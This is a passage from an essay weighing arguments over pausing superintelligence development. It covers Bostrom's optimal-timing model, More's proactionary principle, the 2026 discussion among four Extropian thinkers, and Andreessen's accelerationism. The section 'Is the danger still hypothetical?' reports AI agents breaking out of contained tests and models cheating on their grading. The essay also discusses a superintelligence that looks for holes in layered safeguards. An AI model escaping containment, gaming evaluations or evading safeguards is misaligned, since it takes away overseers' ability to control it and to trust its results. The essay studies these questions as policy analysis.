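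His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

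The model includes only two options, launching now or never, so the 97 per cent is not an estimate of how much risk people should accept. It also compares them only by average years of life. That average is the same whether there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97 per cent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years, though most people would surely see a difference between the two.

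A better model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom finds that the best time to launch, in years from now, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, it is best to launch immediately. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting is mostly pointless. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best wait is less than ten years.

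These waits are probably too short, because the model assumes too many deaths early in a pause. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 per cent a year, which gives people an average of 40 remaining years if the death rate never changes. But at that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the yearly total implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. In reality, most people's risk of dying is low now and rises as they age.

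Correcting Bostrom's death rate makes the best wait much longer. Suppose that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk, and research reduces this by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's rate, the best wait is about eight months, and the risk at launch is still 19 per cent. With the actual rate of 0.76 per cent, the best wait is about eleven years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6 per cent. The true figure is slightly less than eleven years, because the people waiting would age and die at a higher rate.

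Bostrom also tries versions that include people's preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and reluctance to gamble with the life they have. None of these overturns his general conclusion. His most important addition divides the wait into two stages. Before anyone can build superintelligence, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still be useful. Once the real system exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom therefore expects the fastest progress in the first weeks and months of this second stage, followed by diminishing returns.

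He summarises the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then pause for some months or a few years before putting the system into full use. They can shorten the pause if tests suggest the system is safe, and should extend it if the system keeps failing. This supports More's view that an early pause would waste time. But it also gives a reason to pause before the last and most dangerous step, even for people who care only about those now alive and badly want a cure for ageing.

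In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticised the paper, objecting that it leaves out future people, whom many people now alive care about, and ignores consent. He thought most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He wanted a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. The point about consent should be awkward for More, because his own Principles made consent a condition of free experiment. On Häggström's view, an AI company that takes this risk for everyone is doing what More would not allow a government to do.

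Another critic, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. Someone, evidently Bostrom, replied that he did not think concern only for existing people was the correct view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, so its consequences were worth working out. That is fair, and it also means the paper cannot settle whether to pause AI.

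### Would society slow AI down by itself?

A deliberate pause matters less if AI will change the world slowly anyway. In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (22 June 2025) and "The Non-Singular Singularity" (24 August 2025), More defended this possibility. As in 1998, he expected a surge of progress instead of a sudden break, largely because organisations adapt slowly. Customer-management software, for example, works only if salespeople share their leads, and they may not trust one another enough to do so. He expected differing national regulations, established habits and public distrust to slow AI further. He also still doubted that faster computers alone would turn human-level machines into much more intelligent ones.

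A reader of the second essay pointed out that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985, but by only 79 per cent over the next 35 years. Someone, apparently More, agreed in reply that there was no trend towards faster growth and that "so far we have seen no sign" of any effect from AI. The writer added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, which past figures can't rule out.

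Brakes of this kind slow benefits more reliably than dangers. A cure for ageing has to pass through laboratories, clinical trials and hospitals before it saves many people, but an AI can break into computers without waiting for customers to reorganise their businesses. A company can also use its AI for its own research without anyone else's cooperation, as the leading laboratories now do. More could correctly answer that these laboratories still have to buy chips and wait for the results of experiments, but these limits are much looser than those on a hospital or a bank.

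More expects a gradual surge in AI partly because regulation and public distrust will slow it, yet he usually wants to reduce both. If they make AI safer by giving people time to adapt, his principle should count this in their favour. And if he succeeded in removing them, he would have less reason to expect the surge to be gradual.

### Does every pause need a surveillance state?

More's fear of enforcement is the oldest part of his case, and others still share it. At a panel in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

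The force of this point depends on the kind of pause, and Bostrom considers three. In the mildest, the leading company uses some of its lead for extra safety work and resumes when a competitor catches up. This needs no new authority and cannot become permanent, but recent leads have lasted only a few months. A national moratorium can last longer, though it may exempt the armed forces and so move the research into secret military projects. A worldwide ban avoids some of these problems, but it needs strict enforcement and could become permanent, because no country would be left to continue the work.

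Bostrom also suggests a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This falls far short of total surveillance and would not stop small or hidden projects, but it might be enough for a short pause if only a few very large projects could build the most dangerous systems.

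More's objection is strongest against a long ban. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need less equipment to build a dangerous system, so inspectors would have to watch more and more people. Enforcement could come close to the authority he fears over several decades, but it need not during a one-year pause unless the temporary authority refuses to disband. Anyone who proposes a pause should take that possibility seriously, as Bostrom does.

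### Four old friends in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Max More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More met online to discuss these questions. They had argued on the Extropians' mailing list more than twenty years earlier, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) compared the online meeting to a revival. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views" and complained that the public debate had narrowed to total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration.

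Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence will kill everyone if it is built with black-box methods, which don't let its makers see why it does what it does. When More asked whether this applied only to today's language models, Yudkowsky said it applied to anything built that way. He did not expect research into the models' inner workings to be enough. *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) reports that he compared relying on such research to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and still improving.

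Max More found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof, because their endings seemed fixed in advance. He asked why AIs with different training and different pressures would all turn against people, and why they would not accept compromises or settle for a result that was good enough. Yudkowsky replied that Bill Gates wants many things but will not give you a billion dollars, and that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, is as dangerous as one with a single goal.

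This explains how very different AIs could be dangerous without having the same aims. It also assumes that none of their goals includes enough concern for people, which is the point in dispute. Developers train their models to be helpful, and More could say that this gives the models at least some friendly goals. Yudkowsky answers that nobody can yet tell whether a model that gives friendly answers today will still be friendly once it is much more intelligent.

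More also argued that language models were reaching their limits, were running out of good training data, and had done nothing truly novel. The claim about novelty was out of date before the end of the year, by which time AI had solved some famous open problems in mathematics. His claim that future systems might use a different design was more plausible, though by Yudkowsky's argument a new design would help only if its makers could understand it.

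Sandberg, a neuroscientist, took a position between the two. He accepted that the risks were real and that nobody could prove a messy system perfectly safe, but thought that several imperfect safeguards might be enough. He compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If five safeguards each independently catch 90 per cent of failures, only one failure in 100,000 gets through. But a superintelligence might look for the holes and use them together, so the safeguards would no longer be independent. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and thought the practical problem was how to build enough of them.

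Vita-More wanted people to adapt to AI and merge with it. She suggested that machines able to express preferences might deserve moral consideration whether or not they are conscious, and she proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people would take account of those preferences. She said all relationships need some slack, because people stop trading with someone who takes every dime on the table. That advice is sensible for partners of roughly equal power, but it gives much less protection against a machine that no longer needs to trade.

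Asked what to do about a country that broke an agreement not to build AI, Yudkowsky imagined the United States and China bombing North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. More feared that effective prevention would require a global authoritarian regime. Sandberg thought treaties were more powerful than they look, but noted that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor than the large plants needed to enrich uranium.

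Yudkowsky saw more hope in making humans more intelligent. He thought that a hundred very cautious people, copied into computers, might modify one of the group, check the results and continue from there. Max More's older remedy of merging with the machines is similar, but he expected people and AI to develop together, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the enhanced humans to come first.

Yudkowsky said that the four of them differed over factual predictions, not values. That is mostly right, and it marks a change from 2005, when he attacked the proactionary principle itself as unsuitable for dangers of extinction. But he and More still disagree about the burden of proof. More thinks development should continue unless there is a convincing argument that superintelligence would kill people, while Yudkowsky thinks no one should build it without a convincing reason to think people would survive. A short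 pause can be justified without either man proving his case. If a year of safety research would remove a tenth of the risk, someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent, far below Yudkowsky's estimate, already has reason to support a one-year pause.

### Is the danger still hypothetical?

More's principle ranks known threats above hypothetical ones. When he drafted it in 2004, every danger from advanced AI was hypothetical, but by the end of 2026 some no longer were. AI agents had broken into computer systems during tests that were supposed to contain them, and developers had found in their own evaluations that models tried to cheat on their grading. Sandberg told the January meeting that he had nearly synthesised a bioweapon with a language model's help, presumably only on paper. A biosecurity researcher was dismissive at first, but went pale when Sandberg mentioned another paper he had been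 reading.

Extinction will remain hypothetical until it happens, so how the clause applies depends on how someone describes the danger. "AI agents escape their makers' control" is a known threat, while "AI kills everyone" is not. More does not say which description to use. For other technologies, people normally treat the smaller event as evidence about the larger one. A hint of liver damage in the laboratory is a reason to worry about patients before any have died.

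The incidents also bear on the eight conditions that More took from Krishnan. Agents clearly can pursue goals by themselves and act in the world, and some have deceived people. AI also does a growing share of the research that improves AI. If, for illustration, these four conditions are now certain and the other four each have a 50 per cent chance, the product of the eight probabilities rises from 0.4 to about 6 per cent. The AI does not really need to be unique, and dropping that condition raises the product to 12.5 per cent. If a year of research would remove a tenth of that risk, a one-year pause would pass the break-even test.

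Max More could draw a different conclusion from the same incidents. People discovered the break-ins, investigated them and could improve their safeguards, which is how he expects trial and error to work. An agent that cheats on a test doesn't necessarily have an alien morality or any wish to take over. The incidents are good evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but weaker evidence about what a far more intelligent system would do. They also show that people learn a lot by testing real systems, which supports Bostrom's case for a late pause over an early one.

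Under the 2008 version of the principle, known harms of this kind could justify better security, independent testing and a delay in releasing any model that fails the tests. These measures are narrow and proportionate, and the regulator can review them. The known harms alone would not justify a permanent worldwide ban. The case for one depends on the larger danger, to which More's clauses give too little weight.

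### Andreessen's harder line

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposes precaution far more strongly than More does. In a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, he divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear AI, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. The names come from American Prohibition, which Baptists and bootleggers both supported. He argued that the Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover, even when the Baptists are right. He then granted that people's arguments deserve an answer whatever their motives. Like More, he suggested that the fear of being destroyed by our own creations is deeply rooted in our culture, and he traced it to the Greek myth of Prometheus, but the age of a fear does not show that it is mistaken.

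In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen named the precautionary principle as an enemy. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented would be "a form of murder". More also counts these deaths, but he weighs them against others. Andreessen's accusation leaves little room for this, because by his definition even a pause that prevented a disaster would be murder. He also wrote that a long campaign to demoralise society has used names such as existential risk, technology ethics and risk management. The proactionary principle is itself a form of risk management, since it calls for forecasts, devil's advocates and scheduled reviews.

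Andreessen's manifesto clearly resembles Extropian writing, but the evidence of influence is indirect. It ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Friedrich Hayek and Julian Simon, who had shaped the Extropians' outlook, and Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly, who had spoken at their conferences. Kelly had also published his own version of the proactionary principle. The manifesto does not list More or mention his principle. Andreessen may have absorbed some Extropian ideas through Kelly or Kurzweil, but he could have reached the same conclusions from Hayek and Simon alone. In November 2024 More mentioned an essay on effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress that Andreessen had publicly supported. This shows that More knew of the movement, but it is not evidence that its supporters had learned from the Extropians.
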